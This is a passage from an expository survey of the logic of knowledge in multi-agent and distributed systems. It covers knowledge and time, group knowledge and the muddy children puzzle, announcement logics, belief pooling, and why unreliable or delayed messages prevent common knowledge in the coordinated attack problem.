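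- In A, processors exchange messages through buffers, and each step changes the state of at most two components. No group of three or more can ever gain new common knowledge, because every step leaves at least one member's local state unchanged, and that member cannot tell whether the step has happened.
- B has the same processors exchanging the same messages, but Fischer and Immerman count only the global states at the start of each round, when all the buffers are empty. The processors are then always in the same round, and they have common knowledge of which round it is.

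If we evaluate knowledge in A only at the moments considered in B, the processors in A also gain common knowledge. A theorem about what processors can know is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which global states are considered.

Halpern and Moses answered the criticism of informality in the 1990 version, where a formula is true or false only relative to a set of runs, an assignment of basic facts and a view for each agent. Interpreted systems make the same choices explicit through runs and local states, so a modeller who prefers B to A has to specify a different system. Fischer and Immerman had also asked which protocols have a single best choice of states. The later definitions do not resolve this question, and a general answer seems unlikely because the choice depends so much on the purpose of the analysis.

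### Knowledge and time

The truth of a formula built only from basic facts and K operators depends on the current global state. To say that the receiver will eventually know the bit, one needs operators for time:

- ○φ: φ is true at the next moment.
- □φ: φ is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇φ: φ is true now or at some later moment.
- φ U ψ: ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment until then.

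The truth of a formula that contains only time operators depends on a single run, while the truth of a formula with K can also depend on other runs. The statement about the receiver becomes ◇(K_R (bit = 0) ∨ K_R (bit = 1)), where ∨ means "or". This formula is false in a run where the line loses every message. If the modeller excludes such runs, the formula is true throughout the system.

The most natural law connecting knowledge and time is

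K_i ○φ → ○K_i φ.

In words, if an agent knows that φ will be true at the next moment, then at the next moment it will know that φ is true. This holds if agent i has perfect recall and the system is synchronous, which means that every agent's local state includes the time. Suppose K_i ○φ is true at (r, m):

1. Take any point that agent i cannot distinguish from (r, m + 1). By synchrony its time is also m + 1, so it has the form (r′, m + 1).
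2. By perfect recall, the agent could not distinguish (r, m) from (r′, m) one moment earlier either.
3. Since K_i ○φ is true at (r, m), ○φ is true at (r′, m), and so φ is true at (r′, m + 1).
4. This covers every point the agent considers possible at (r, m + 1), so K_i φ is true there.

The bit example shows that without synchrony, an agent with perfect recall can fail to know at one moment what it knew a moment earlier would be true. At time 0, R knows the protocol, so it knows that at the next moment S will have just sent a message. Suppose the line loses that message. At time 1, R's local state is still blank, as it was at time 0, so R considers it possible that it is still time 0 and S has sent nothing.

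Synchrony without perfect recall is not enough either. An agent might see a coin land heads and, one moment later, remember only the time. When it saw the coin, the agent knew that the coin would still show heads a moment later, but when that moment comes, it no longer knows that the coin shows heads.

Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, prove that this law, added to S5 and the standard laws of time, gives a complete axiom system for synchronous systems with perfect recall. With perfect recall alone, a weaker law survives: K_i □φ → □K_i φ, so an agent that knows φ will always be true will always know φ. An early draft of the textbook conjectured that this was the only extra axiom needed. Van der Meyden refuted the conjecture in 1994, and the axiom that does the job is harder to read:

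K_i φ₁ ∧ ○(K_i φ₂ ∧ ¬K_i φ₃) → ¬K_i ¬(K_i φ₁ U (K_i φ₂ U ¬φ₃)).

If the agent knows φ₁ now, and one moment later knows φ₂ but not φ₃, then it now considers possible a run in which it knows φ₁ until it knows φ₂, and keeps knowing φ₂ until φ₃ is false. The axiom uses "until" where the simpler law uses "next" because an agent without a clock cannot tell how long each stage lasts.

Such assumptions also affect how hard it is to decide whether a formula is a law. Halpern and Vardi studied sixteen combinations of four assumptions: perfect recall, synchrony, a single initial state, and a mirror image of perfect recall under which agents never learn anything that would let them tell runs apart. With six languages for each combination, this gave 96 logics. Synchrony and a single initial state make no difference on their own, but perfect recall makes a large one:

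| Language with time operators | No perfect recall or no-learning assumption | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | PSPACE | Doubly exponential time |
| Two or more agents | PSPACE | A tower of exponentials, whose height depends on the formula |
| Two or more agents, with common knowledge | EXPTIME | No algorithm exists |

The height of the tower grows with the number of times the formula switches from one agent's knowledge to another's. The height is four for K_1 ¬K_2 K_1 p, which has three alternating operators. Roughly, a procedure has to track the set of histories that agent 1 still considers possible, for each of them the set that agent 2 considers possible, and so on. Each new layer of sets is exponentially larger than the last. With common knowledge the layers never end, and Halpern and colleagues point out that no complete axiom system can then exist.

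Evaluating a formula in a given finite structure takes little computation in the logic without time. With perfect recall, that option is mostly unavailable, because even a finite program can generate an unlimited number of histories.

### When S5 leaves laws out

The laws of S5 hold in every system, but some systems obey further laws that do not mention time at all. In their 1986 paper, Fagin and colleagues consider agents that observe some fixed state of nature, such as today's weather, and then communicate. They make three assumptions:

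- The agents have perfect recall.
- Each agent's initial observation depends only on nature, and not on what the others observe.
- Nature has no effect on what happens afterwards, for example on whether messages arrive.

An extra law then holds: if the agents' combined information rules out a state of nature, at least one of them can rule it out alone. For example, if no agent can rule out rain alone, each could have made its own observations in the rain. Since the observations are independent, all the agents could have made theirs together, and since rain does not affect what happens afterwards, they could all have reached their present local states. So their combined information does not rule out rain either.

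This law rules out a state of knowledge that S5 allows. In that state, Alice does not know whether it is raining in San Francisco, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob does not know that it is dry.

1. Since Alice does not know that it is raining, she considers possible a point t where it is dry.
2. At t, Bob does not know that it is dry, and neither does Alice.
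3. By the extra law, their combined information at t does not rule out rain. So there is a point u where it is raining and both have the same local states as at t.
4. Alice considers u possible too. Since it is raining there, Bob knows at u that it is raining.
5. Bob has the same local state at t, so he also knows at t that it is raining. But at t it is dry, and nobody can know what is false.

The argument fails if the fact in question affects communication. Suppose the fact is that the line from Alice to Bob is working. Alice has sent Bob a greeting. If the line works, Bob has received the greeting and knows that the line works. If the line is down, he cannot tell whether it failed or Alice sent nothing. Alice does not know which is the case, so she is in the state that the extra law ruled out for rain.

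Forgetting also makes that state possible. Suppose Alice knows that Bob never forgets that it is raining but may forget that it is dry. While it is raining, Bob tells her that he knows whether it is raining, and then that he does not know it is dry. For all Alice can tell, Bob either knows that it is raining or knew that it was dry and has forgotten.

Fagin and colleagues prove that dropping any one of the three assumptions makes every state of knowledge that S5 allows attainable again, so S5 is complete again. Someone who uses S5 to reason about ideal sensors will prove nothing false, but will miss some conclusions that the system's design guarantees.

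## What a group knows, and the muddy children

The laws of S5 describe one agent's knowledge at a time. To analyse what a network needs to know before it can act, Halpern and Moses also had to say what it means for a group to know something, and they thought several answers reasonable. For a group G, from weakest to strongest:

- **Distributed knowledge, D φ:** someone who had the information of every member would know φ.
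- **Someone knows, S φ:** at least one member knows φ.
- **Mutual knowledge, E φ:** every member knows φ.
- **k-fold mutual knowledge, E^k φ:** "everyone knows that" applies k times. For example, E² φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ.
- **Common knowledge, C φ:** E^k φ is true for every k.

Each level implies the one before it. Cφ implies every E^k φ by definition. E^{k+1} φ means that everyone knows E^k φ, and only true things can be known, so E^k φ follows. Eφ implies Sφ because a group has at least one member, and Sφ implies Dφ because the group's combined information includes that member's. Dφ implies φ because no member's information rules out the actual world.

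None of these implications can be reversed. In the three-card game, suppose again that Anna holds A and Bob holds B, and that there is also a coin in a closed box, which neither has seen:

| Fact | Level it reaches | Level it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| The coin shows heads | True | D |
| The face-down card is C | D | S |
| Anna holds A | S | E |
| The deal is not (B, C) | E | E² |
| The deal is not (B, A) | E² | E³ |

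Halpern and Moses point out that when the processors in a network have separate memories, different tasks also require different levels of group knowledge. In a deadlock, for example, processors wait for each other in a circle. Their combined information reveals the deadlock, but possibly no single processor knows of it, so a detection algorithm has to turn distributed knowledge into knowledge that some processor has. Gray's two generals need common knowledge, the highest level, and E^k is not enough for any k. If all processors share one memory and know only what it contains, all the levels from D to C are equivalent.

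### Reading the levels off the graph

One can draw a Kripke structure as a graph, with a line between two worlds for each agent who cannot tell them apart. The six deals of the card game form a ring:

(A, B) –Anna– (A, C) –Bob– (B, C) –Anna– (B, A) –Bob– (C, A) –Anna– (C, B) –Bob– (A, B)

Every agent's lines also connect each world to itself. At a world s:

- D φ is true if φ is true at every world that all members' lines connect to s. The relation for D is therefore the intersection of the members' relations.
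- E φ is true if φ is true at every world one step from s, along any member's line.
- E^k φ is true if φ is true at every world that k steps can reach.
- C φ is true if φ is true at every world that any finite number of steps can reach.

From (A, B), Anna's line leads to (A, C) and Bob's to (C, B). No other deal is joined to (A, B) by both players' lines, so they have distributed knowledge of the whole deal. It takes two steps to reach (B, C) and three to reach (B, A), which explains the last two rows of the table. Since the ring connects all six deals, the players have common knowledge only of what is true in all of them, such as the fact that they hold different cards.

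The relations for D and C are equivalence relations, so both operators obey S5. E does not, because positive introspection fails: everyone knows that the deal is not (B, C), but not everyone knows that everyone knows it. D also obeys a law that Baltag and Smets (2021), in *Learning What Others Know*, call monotonicity. If a group has distributed knowledge of something, so does every larger group that contains it.

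### Common knowledge as a fixed point

The definition of common knowledge as an infinite list of statements makes it hard to see how anyone could acquire it. Halpern and Moses give a second definition, in which Cφ is the greatest solution of the equation

X = E(φ ∧ X).

Here X stands for a set of worlds. The equation requires X to contain exactly those worlds where everyone knows both that φ is true and that the actual world belongs to X. The empty set always satisfies the equation. If φ is the statement that Anna and Bob hold different cards, the set of all six deals also satisfies it, and this is the greatest solution. If φ is the statement that the deal is not (B, A), the empty set is the only solution. If X contained any deal, it would also have to contain that deal's neighbours, then their neighbours, and eventually (B, A), where φ is false.

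The same argument shows that the two definitions agree. If a world belongs to a solution X, then φ and X are true at every world one step away, therefore at every world two steps away, and so on. So φ is true at every reachable world, which makes Cφ true at the original world. Every solution is therefore contained in Cφ. Cφ is also a solution itself, and this law, Cφ ↔ E(φ ∧ Cφ), is called the fixed-point axiom.

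Proofs that something is common knowledge usually use the induction rule. If φ → E(φ ∧ ψ) is true at every world, then so is φ → Cψ. The premise must hold at every world. For example, at (A, B), both players know that the deal is not (B, C). At (A, C), the deal is still not (B, C), but Bob does not know this, so the rule does not apply.

Suppose a father tells his children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. Let φ mean that he has said this in front of everyone, and ψ that it is true. Whenever φ is true, all the children know φ and ψ, so by the induction rule ψ is common knowledge. This assumes that they all hear and understand him at the same moment, and that this too is common knowledge. The children enter a single state in which everyone knows both ψ and that they are in that state, as the equation describes, so they do not have to learn E ψ, E² ψ and the rest one by one. The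 second definition also matters for weaker forms of common knowledge that involve time, where the two definitions are not always equivalent.

### Three children, two of them muddy

The muddy children puzzle shows how much such an announcement can do. In the version by Jon Barwise that Halpern and Moses analyse, each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. The father says that at least one child has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that their own is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same time.

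Suppose Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. Three digits can represent each world, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean, so the actual world is 110. At the start there are eight worlds, and each child's lines connect pairs of worlds that differ only in that child's digit.

| Moment | Worlds left | Alice considers possible | Carol considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | All eight | 110, 010 | 110, 111 |
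| After he speaks | All except 000 | 110, 010 | 110, 111 |
| After all answer "no" | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110 | 110, 111 |
| After Alice and Bob answer "yes" | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The first answers rule out 100, 010 and 001, because in each of these worlds the only muddy child would have seen two clean faces and answered "yes". Alice had considered only 010 and 110 possible, so she now knows that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way about 100. In the second round both say "yes" while Carol says "no". Had Carol been muddy too, nobody could have said "yes" in that round, so she now knows that she is clean.

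If k children are muddy, they all answer "yes" in round k. With three muddy children, for example, each reasons that if they themselves were clean, the other two would have answered "yes" in round 2.

### What the father adds

All three children can see mud, so they already know what the father tells them. In the table, his remark doesn't change which worlds Alice or Carol considers possible. It removes only 000, a world that every child had already ruled out.

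But 000 was two steps away from 110. Alice considered 010 possible, and there Bob would see no mud and consider 000 possible. So before the father spoke, Alice did not know that Bob knew that someone was muddy. With k muddy children, 000 is k steps away, so before the announcement E^{k−1} holds for the fact that someone is muddy, but E^k does not. The announcement makes that fact common knowledge.

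Without the announcement, the children would all answer "no" however many times the father asked. In all eight worlds, each child considers it possible that they themselves are clean, so every child answers "no". The answers therefore rule out no worlds, and the next round starts with the same eight.

The father would achieve nothing by telling each child the same thing without the others noticing. For all Alice knows, he has told Bob nothing. If she is clean, Bob could then see two clean faces and still have no reason to think he is muddy, so his "no" gives her no information.

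Halpern and Moses note that E^k is enough when k children are muddy, so the children do not strictly need common knowledge. With two, it would be enough for Alice and Bob each to know that the other had heard that someone was muddy. A public announcement has the advantage of working for any number of muddy children.

### Announcements and events as updates

In 1989 Jan Plaza turned this deletion of worlds into a logic of public announcements. The formula [!A]φ means that if A is true, φ is true after someone truthfully announces A to everyone. To evaluate it, one deletes every world where A is false and checks φ in what remains. The main law connecting announcements with knowledge is

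[!A]K_i φ ↔ (A → K_i [!A]φ).

In words, if A is true, agent i will know φ after A is announced exactly when i already knows that φ would be true after the announcement. Together with similar laws for "not" and "and", this law lets us rewrite any formula that doesn't involve common knowledge as an equivalent formula with no announcements.

The first round of answers amounts to announcing that no child knows that they are muddy. This is true until the children hear it. Alice and Bob then know that they are muddy, which makes the statement false. So a true announcement does not always make its content common knowledge.

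Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki extended the method in 1998 to events that agents observe differently. Their event models resemble Kripke structures, but have events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to happen, and each agent has a relation linking the events that the agent cannot tell apart. An update pairs each world with each event whose precondition is true there. An agent cannot tell two pairs apart if the agent can distinguish neither their worlds nor their events.

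Suppose, for example, that Alice and Carol see the father whisper to Bob but do not hear what he says. He either tells Bob that someone is muddy (event t) or says something irrelevant (event n), and only Bob can tell the two apart. Event t can happen in seven worlds and n in all eight, so the update produces fifteen pairs. The actual pair is (110, t). Alice also considers (010, n) possible, and there Bob considers (000, n) possible, so she still does not know that Bob knows that someone is muddy.

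### Updates compared with runs

This approach is known as dynamic epistemic logic. In it, one starts from the present situation and calculates how each event changes it, whereas with interpreted systems one starts from all possible complete histories, or runs. Updates are convenient for puzzles and card games, where the events are few and easy to describe, while runs suit a protocol that operates indefinitely.

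*Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Pacuit, 2007) showed how to translate updates into histories. A world followed by the events so far, such as "110, the father speaks, all say no", is already a history. Replacing each update in a formula with a "next" operator labelled by the same event preserves the formula's truth value.

Not every system of histories can arise this way. When events leave the basic facts unchanged, van Benthem and colleagues prove that a system comes from updates exactly when it meets four conditions. Two are synchrony and perfect recall, as in the previous section, with the number of past events serving as the time. The other two are roughly:

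- **No miracles:** agents learn to tell two histories apart only by observing a difference between events.
- **Bisimulation invariance:** whether an event can happen depends only on the basic facts and on what agents know about them and about each other.

The system of the sender and receiver is not synchronous, so updates cannot generate it in this way. The limitation may lie in the translation rather than in updates themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes an alternative by Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel (2011), in which an agent can be unsure whether one or two ticks of the clock have passed.

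Van Benthem and colleagues also question the assumption in Plaza's logic that agents can announce anything true. The muddy children may only answer the father's question. If they could speak freely, Alice could tell Bob that he is muddy. When announcements are restricted in this way, the law given above fails. Van Benthem and colleagues provide a complete set of axioms in which "A is true" and "someone can announce A" are separate conditions.

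Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Ruan (2011), in *Connecting dynamic epistemic and temporal epistemic logics*, translate partly because most programs for checking such formulas work with systems over time. They knew of only one, DEMO, that worked with updates. Given a starting structure and a formula about updates, they construct an interpreted system containing just the histories that the formula refers to. They report that DEMO took 1,864 seconds to check a well-known riddle about a sum and a product, while a checker for systems over time took 90 seconds on the same computer.

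### From distributed to common knowledge

Anna and Bob can turn their distributed knowledge of the deal into common knowledge by announcing their cards. More generally, van Benthem and colleagues report that if agents may announce anything true, they can turn distributed knowledge of any plain fact into common knowledge through some sequence of announcements.

It does not work for every statement about knowledge. In *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge*, Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2026) give the example "p is true and Anna does not know it". If Bob knows this, he and Anna have distributed knowledge of it. But if he tells her, she learns p and the statement becomes false. Anna can never know the statement, since she would have to know both p and that she does not know p.

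Announcements also have practical limits. Baltag and Smets point out that after an announcement, an agent can lack a formula for something it could express before, so a group that speaks in the wrong order may fail to pool everything its members know. If Alice shares a secret number with Bob while Carol watches, Carol has to consider infinitely many possible messages, one for each number.

Ågotnes and Wang avoid both difficulties with an operator for sharing everything at once, which they call resolution. It replaces each member's relation with the intersection of all the members' relations. Afterwards all members consider the same worlds possible, so whatever one of them knows is common knowledge among them. If R_G φ means that φ is true after group G has shared its information, then for each member i,

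R_G K_i φ ↔ D_G R_G φ.

A member will know φ after the sharing exactly when the group already has distributed knowledge that φ will be true then. Bob's statement about Anna does not meet this condition.

Ågotnes and Wang assume that outsiders notice the sharing. If Anna and Bob show each other their cards in front of Carol, she learns that both know the deal, but not the deal itself. Balbiani and colleagues remove this assumption. If Anna and Bob show each other their cards without Carol noticing, she still considers it possible that neither knows the deal. If Anna later shares everything with Carol, Bob does not know that Carol has learned the deal.

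What agents know then depends on which exchanges they took part in, so Balbiani and colleagues evaluate formulas at a world together with a history of exchanges. The added realism makes the logic considerably more complicated. The law above no longer holds in general. They prove completeness for a replacement set of axioms, but its proofs can require infinitely many premises, and they leave common knowledge for later work.

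*Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* (Baltag and Smets, 2025) considers agents who can read different databases, where everyone knows who reads which. Suppose Anna reads Bob's and Carol reads Dan's. Anna then knows what was previously distributed knowledge between her and Bob, and likewise for Carol and Dan. What will be common knowledge between Anna and Carol therefore depends on what Anna and Bob together know beforehand about what Carol and Dan together know, and so on without end. Baltag and Smets call this common distributed knowledge. Their logic also covers knowledge of values such as passwords, and they prove that it is complete and decidable (an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a law).

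### When agents pool beliefs

Pooling knowledge can never produce a contradiction, because every agent considers the actual world possible and so it remains in the intersection. This doesn't hold for beliefs. If Anna believes that a lamp is on and Bob believes that it is off, no world is compatible with both beliefs, so the intersection is empty and, by the rule for D, the group believes everything. *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* allows this and requires consistency only of individual agents.

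Another approach is to pool the agents' observations. In *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024), agents use earlier observations to work out the present value of something they cannot see. If Anna saw the lamp on at noon and Bob saw it off at one o'clock, their beliefs conflict, even though their observations are compatible. The group combines the observations and believes that the lamp is off. This guarantees that the group's beliefs are consistent, but only because all the observations are correct.

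Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) allow contradictions and measure them. Each agent has a list of beliefs with weights, and the group adds up the weights. The strength of a group belief depends on how much weight one can remove before the belief no longer follows. The degree of disagreement is the smallest weight one must remove to make the combined list consistent.

They illustrate this with a committee that agrees to fund a project only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Suppose Ann believes with weight 3 that the idea is innovative, and Cath believes with weight 1 that it is not. Bob believes with weight 2 that the team is strong, and John believes with weight 4 that it is not. If all four are much more certain of the rule, dropping Cath's belief and Bob's restores consistency while giving up the least total weight, which is 3, so the disagreement has degree 3. The remaining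 beliefs imply that the committee should reject the project. The result depends on comparing one person's weights with another's, which is often difficult in practice.

In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) start from agents' evidence, some of which may be false. An agent believes a claim if it follows from evidence that none of the agent's other evidence contradicts, and knows the claim if that supporting evidence is also true. They define group belief and knowledge the same way, using the members' pooled evidence. Group beliefs are then always consistent, but a group can fail to know, or even believe, something that every member knows.

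In their example, a man is on trial for murdering his wife, and he counts as guilty if he killed her or intended to. He did both. A juror has true testimony that he intended to kill her and a false alibi for the time of the killing. A detective has a true eyewitness report of the killing and forged love letters that suggest he had no such intention. Each person's evidence is consistent, so each knows he is guilty. When they combine their evidence, the alibi contradicts the eyewitness report and the letters contradict the testimony. This leaves no uncontested evidence of guilt, so the group no longer believes he is guilty.

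This violates monotonicity, and other researchers have proposed definitions that preserve it. Baltag and colleagues reply that people cannot separate what they know from what they merely believe, so they cannot share only their knowledge. The most they can do is share all their evidence, and the new definition gives exactly what each of them will know afterwards. A weaker law still holds, namely that if one member knows something and the whole group believes it, the whole group knows it.

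The reply is convincing if knowledge can be lost when misleading evidence turns up. Hintikka attributed a stricter idea of knowledge to many philosophers, on which no further inquiry could undermine what a person knows. On that idea, the juror and the detective never knew the man was guilty. The problem does not arise for processors whose knowledge follows from their local states, because a local state never rules out the actual world, so monotonicity holds.

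## Why unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge

Gray's two generals need common knowledge but can communicate only over an unreliable link. In the version that Halpern and Moses analyse, two divisions of an army camp on hills above a valley, with the enemy below. The divisions win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals start without a plan to attack. General A wants to arrange a joint attack for the next day, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. Their only link is a messenger who normally takes an hour but may get lost or be captured by the enemy. Although the messenger gets through every time that night, the generals can never arrange the attack, however long they exchange messages.

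### Each delivery adds one level

Suppose A sends the order "attack at dawn", B acknowledges it, A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Let φ mean that A has sent the order.

| Messages delivered | New knowledge | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_B φ | A does not know that the order arrived |
| 2 | K_A K_B φ | B does not know that the acknowledgement arrived |
| 3 | K_B K_A K_B φ | A does not know that the third message arrived |

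After one delivery, A will not attack, because A does not know whether the order arrived, and B would stay in camp without it. B can work this out, so B will not attack until sure that A has received the acknowledgement. The same reasoning applies after every later delivery.

One can draw the situations as a graph, as with the card game. Each number below is the number of messages delivered by dawn, assuming that the next message went astray:

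no order sent –B– 0 –A– 1 –B– 2 –A– 3 –B– …

Neighbouring situations differ only in whether one message arrived, and the sender of that message cannot tell whether it did. If no message arrived, B cannot tell whether A sent an order. After k deliveries, the situation where φ is false is k + 1 steps away, so E^k φ is true and E^{k+1} φ is false. Common knowledge of φ would require that situation to be unreachable, but it can be reached from every situation in the graph in a finite number of steps.

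Yemini and Cohen proved in 1979, without mentioning knowledge, that a cleverer exchange of messages does not help. Suppose some protocol lets the generals attack after k + 1 deliveries. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Since the generals always attack together, the intended receiver must also attack either way. So k deliveries would have been enough, and repeating the argument reduces the number to zero. The generals would then attack even if no message were delivered, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the attack.

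Halpern and Moses split the problem into two claims: that a joint attack requires common knowledge, and that unreliable messages cannot produce it. Each claim also applies to many other tasks and networks. Halpern (2018) observes in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that the two claims together explain why the attack is impossible, a result that was already known.

### A joint attack requires common knowledge

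Assume that each general follows a deterministic protocol, so their history and clock reading determine what they do. The protocols are correct if neither general ever attacks without the other. Let ψ mean that both generals are attacking.

1. Suppose both attack at some point, and take any point that A cannot distinguish from it.
2. A has the same history at both points, so A attacks at the other point too.
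3. Since the protocols are correct, B also attacks there. So ψ is true at every point A considers possible, which means that K_A ψ is true.
4. The same argument for B gives K_B ψ. So ψ → Eψ holds at every point of the system.
5. By the induction rule, ψ → Cψ also holds at every point.

The argument applies to any action that agents are certain to perform together, because it does not depend on messages. Even if the generals were simple machines that did not reason about each other, their designer could not have made them attack in perfect coordination without also giving them common knowledge of the attack.

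### Removing messages one at a time

For the other claim, Halpern and Moses use two conditions to describe a system in which nothing guarantees delivery:

- At any moment, it is possible that no message will arrive from then on.
- If an agent receives nothing during some period, it considers it possible that nobody else received anything during that period either.

For any run r, a silent run is one with the same starting conditions and clock readings as r, but in which no message arrives before time t. The theorem is that a fact is common knowledge at time t in r exactly when it is common knowledge at time t in the silent run.

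The proof uses a property of common knowledge. If at least one member of a group has the same history at two points, then Cφ is true at both points or at neither. Suppose Cφ is true at one of them. Every member then knows Cφ at that point, including the member whose history is the same at both. Since knowledge depends only on history, that member also knows Cφ at the other point. Cφ must therefore be true there too, because only true statements can be known.

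The rest is an induction on the number of messages that arrive in r before time t:

1. If none arrive, every agent has the same history in r as in the silent run, so the two runs agree about Cφ.
2. Suppose the theorem holds for runs with at most k arrivals, and k + 1 messages arrive in r. Let j be the agent that receives the last of them, and let i be another member of the group. After that moment, i receives nothing before t.
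3. By the second condition, there is a run r′ that matches r up to that moment and gives i the same history until t, but in which j's last message does not arrive.
4. Because i cannot tell r from r′, the two runs agree about Cφ. At most k messages arrive in r′, so r′ agrees with the silent run. Therefore r does too.

It follows that the generals never attack under any correct protocol. A joint attack requires common knowledge of ψ. In a silent run the generals do not attack, so ψ is false and cannot be common knowledge. By the theorem, ψ is not common knowledge in any other run either, however many messages arrive.

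Halpern and Moses prove the theorem for every way of ascribing knowledge in which agents know only truths and what they know depends only on their histories. The possible-worlds definition is one of many that qualify, so the theorem does not depend on choosing an especially demanding definition of knowledge.

The infinite list in the definition of common knowledge does not cause the impossibility either. In the three-card game, three steps are enough to reach every deal, so E³φ already implies Cφ. Fischer and Immerman showed that in any system whose agents have finitely many local states, E^k is equivalent to common knowledge for some k. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) points out that the impossibility applies to such systems too. Generals with finite memories can count only a limited number of messages, and the k they need is larger than that number.

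### What happens without each assumption

If the generals may attack without receiving any messages, the problem becomes trivial. They can agree beforehand to attack at dawn whatever happens, and if both can see the same clock, they will attack together. The assumption that they have no initial plan excludes this solution. It also reflects the practical problem, which is to act on something that only one general has learned.

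The generals cannot guarantee a joint attack by tossing coins. If a general's history includes the results of the tosses, the history still determines what the general does, so the same proof applies. Randomness helps only if the generals accept some risk that one of them will attack alone.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study a protocol that George Varghese and Nancy Lynch designed for such generals. It lasts R rounds and must lead to an attack if both generals are willing and every message arrives. General A secretly rolls a fair R-sided die and includes the result in every message. Each general tracks an information level, which measures how many layers of "A knows that B knows" the messages have built up. At the end, a willing general attacks if this level is at least the number rolled.

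The two levels never differ by more than one, so at most one of the R possible numbers causes one general to attack alone. The risk is therefore at most 1/R, provided that the enemy cannot see the die when choosing which messengers to stop. With ten rounds it is 10 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes a hundred. Varghese and Lynch had proved that no protocol can guarantee a risk below 1/(R + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum later raised this limit to 1/R, which shows that no protocol can improve on the 1/R guarantee.

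The generals can do much better if they know how likely a messenger is to get through. If each messenger independently has an even chance, A can send ten at once and attack at dawn regardless, and the chance that none of them reaches B is 1 in 1,024. This plan also drops the assumption that nobody attacks without messages.

Halpern explains that the usual statement of the problem leaves out such probabilities because messages in real networks often fail due to congestion, and the probability of congestion is extremely hard to estimate. Ariel Rubinstein later studied the problem as a game with probabilities and payoffs. Dropping only the requirement that the generals attack simultaneously does not make the problem solvable, because they still cannot guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

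### Messages that always arrive

Suppose instead that every message arrives eventually, but nothing limits how long it takes. The first of the two conditions then changes: at any moment, it is possible that no message will arrive for an arbitrarily long but finite time. The second condition stays the same, and the induction used only that condition, so Halpern and Moses obtain the same theorem for these systems. A sender cannot tell whether a message has arrived or is still on its way. In such a system it can never become common knowledge that any message has arrived, and the generals still cannot attack.

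Halpern and Moses show that a fixed limit on the delay does not solve the problem. In their example, two processors, R2 and D2, have a link that never loses a message. Anything R2 sends reaches D2 either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and this is common knowledge. At time t_S, R2 sends a message m that does not include the time. D2 receives it at time t_D.

| Knowledge | When it begins | Reason |
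|---|---|---|
| D2 knows that R2 sent m | t_D | D2 has received m |
| R2 knows that D2 knows this | t_S + ε | m may have taken ε seconds |
| D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows this | t_D + ε | m may have arrived at once, in which case R2 sent it only at t_D |
| R2 knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows this | t_S + 2ε | m may have arrived only at t_S + ε |

Each further layer of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so R2 and D2 never reach it.

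A graph of the runs gives the same result. Let ε be one second, and let (0, 1) stand for the run in which R2 sends m at second 0 and D2 receives it at second 1. R2 cannot distinguish runs with the same sending time, and D2 cannot distinguish runs with the same arrival time. If (0, 1) is what actually happened, the graph includes this chain:

(0, 1) –D2– (1, 1) –R2– (1, 2) –D2– (2, 2) –R2– (2, 3) –D2– (3, 3) –R2– …

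At two and a half seconds, R2 has not yet sent m in the run (3, 3), which is five steps from the actual run. At any later time, a run further along the chain is one in which R2 has not yet sent m, so it is never common knowledge that R2 has sent it. With a smaller ε, each layer of knowledge arrives sooner, but the chain still has no end. Fagin and colleagues note, for a similar example, that even guaranteed delivery within a nanosecond would not be enough.

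Either of two changes makes common knowledge possible:

- **An exact delay.** If it is common knowledge that every message takes exactly ε seconds, D2 can work out when R2 sent m, and R2 knows when D2 receives it. At t_S + ε, it becomes common knowledge that R2 sent m.
- **A shared clock and a timestamp.** Suppose both can see the same clock and R2 writes the sending time in the message. At t_S + ε the clock shows both of them that the message must have arrived, and D2 has read when R2 sent it. It is then common knowledge that R2 sent it, although R2 still does not know whether it took ε seconds or none.

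A shared clock would not be enough without the timestamp. The chain compares different runs at the same time, so it remains even if both processors know the time. Uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge in this example. If every message took exactly a year, R2 and D2 would attain common knowledge after a year.

### Why everyone must change at once

Both changes create a moment at which R2's knowledge and D2's knowledge change together. Halpern and Moses show that this must happen whenever a group gains common knowledge. Suppose φ is not common knowledge at time t but is at time t + 1, and one member's local state stays the same. At t + 1, this member knows that φ is common knowledge. Since its local state was the same at t, it also knew this at t. But then φ was already common knowledge at t, which contradicts the assumption. So every member's local state must change between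 t and t + 1.

Simultaneous events can also create common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues consider events that each agent registers in its own local state, such as the ticks of a shared clock. If the system guarantees that all the agents register such an event at the same time, then whenever it happens, it is common knowledge that it is happening. Fagin and colleagues also give the example of shaking hands, which neither person can do alone. This helps to explain why people shake hands to seal an agreement.

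Real machines, however, are never perfectly in step. Fagin and colleagues call this temporal imprecision and define it for time that advances in whole ticks. For every run r, every time m and every group of at least two agents, there must be two members i and j and some other point p such that i's local state at p is the one it has at (r, m), while j's is the one it has at (r, m + 1). In other words, i cannot tell whether j is already a tick ahead. This gives a short chain:

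(r, m) –i– p –j– (r, m + 1)

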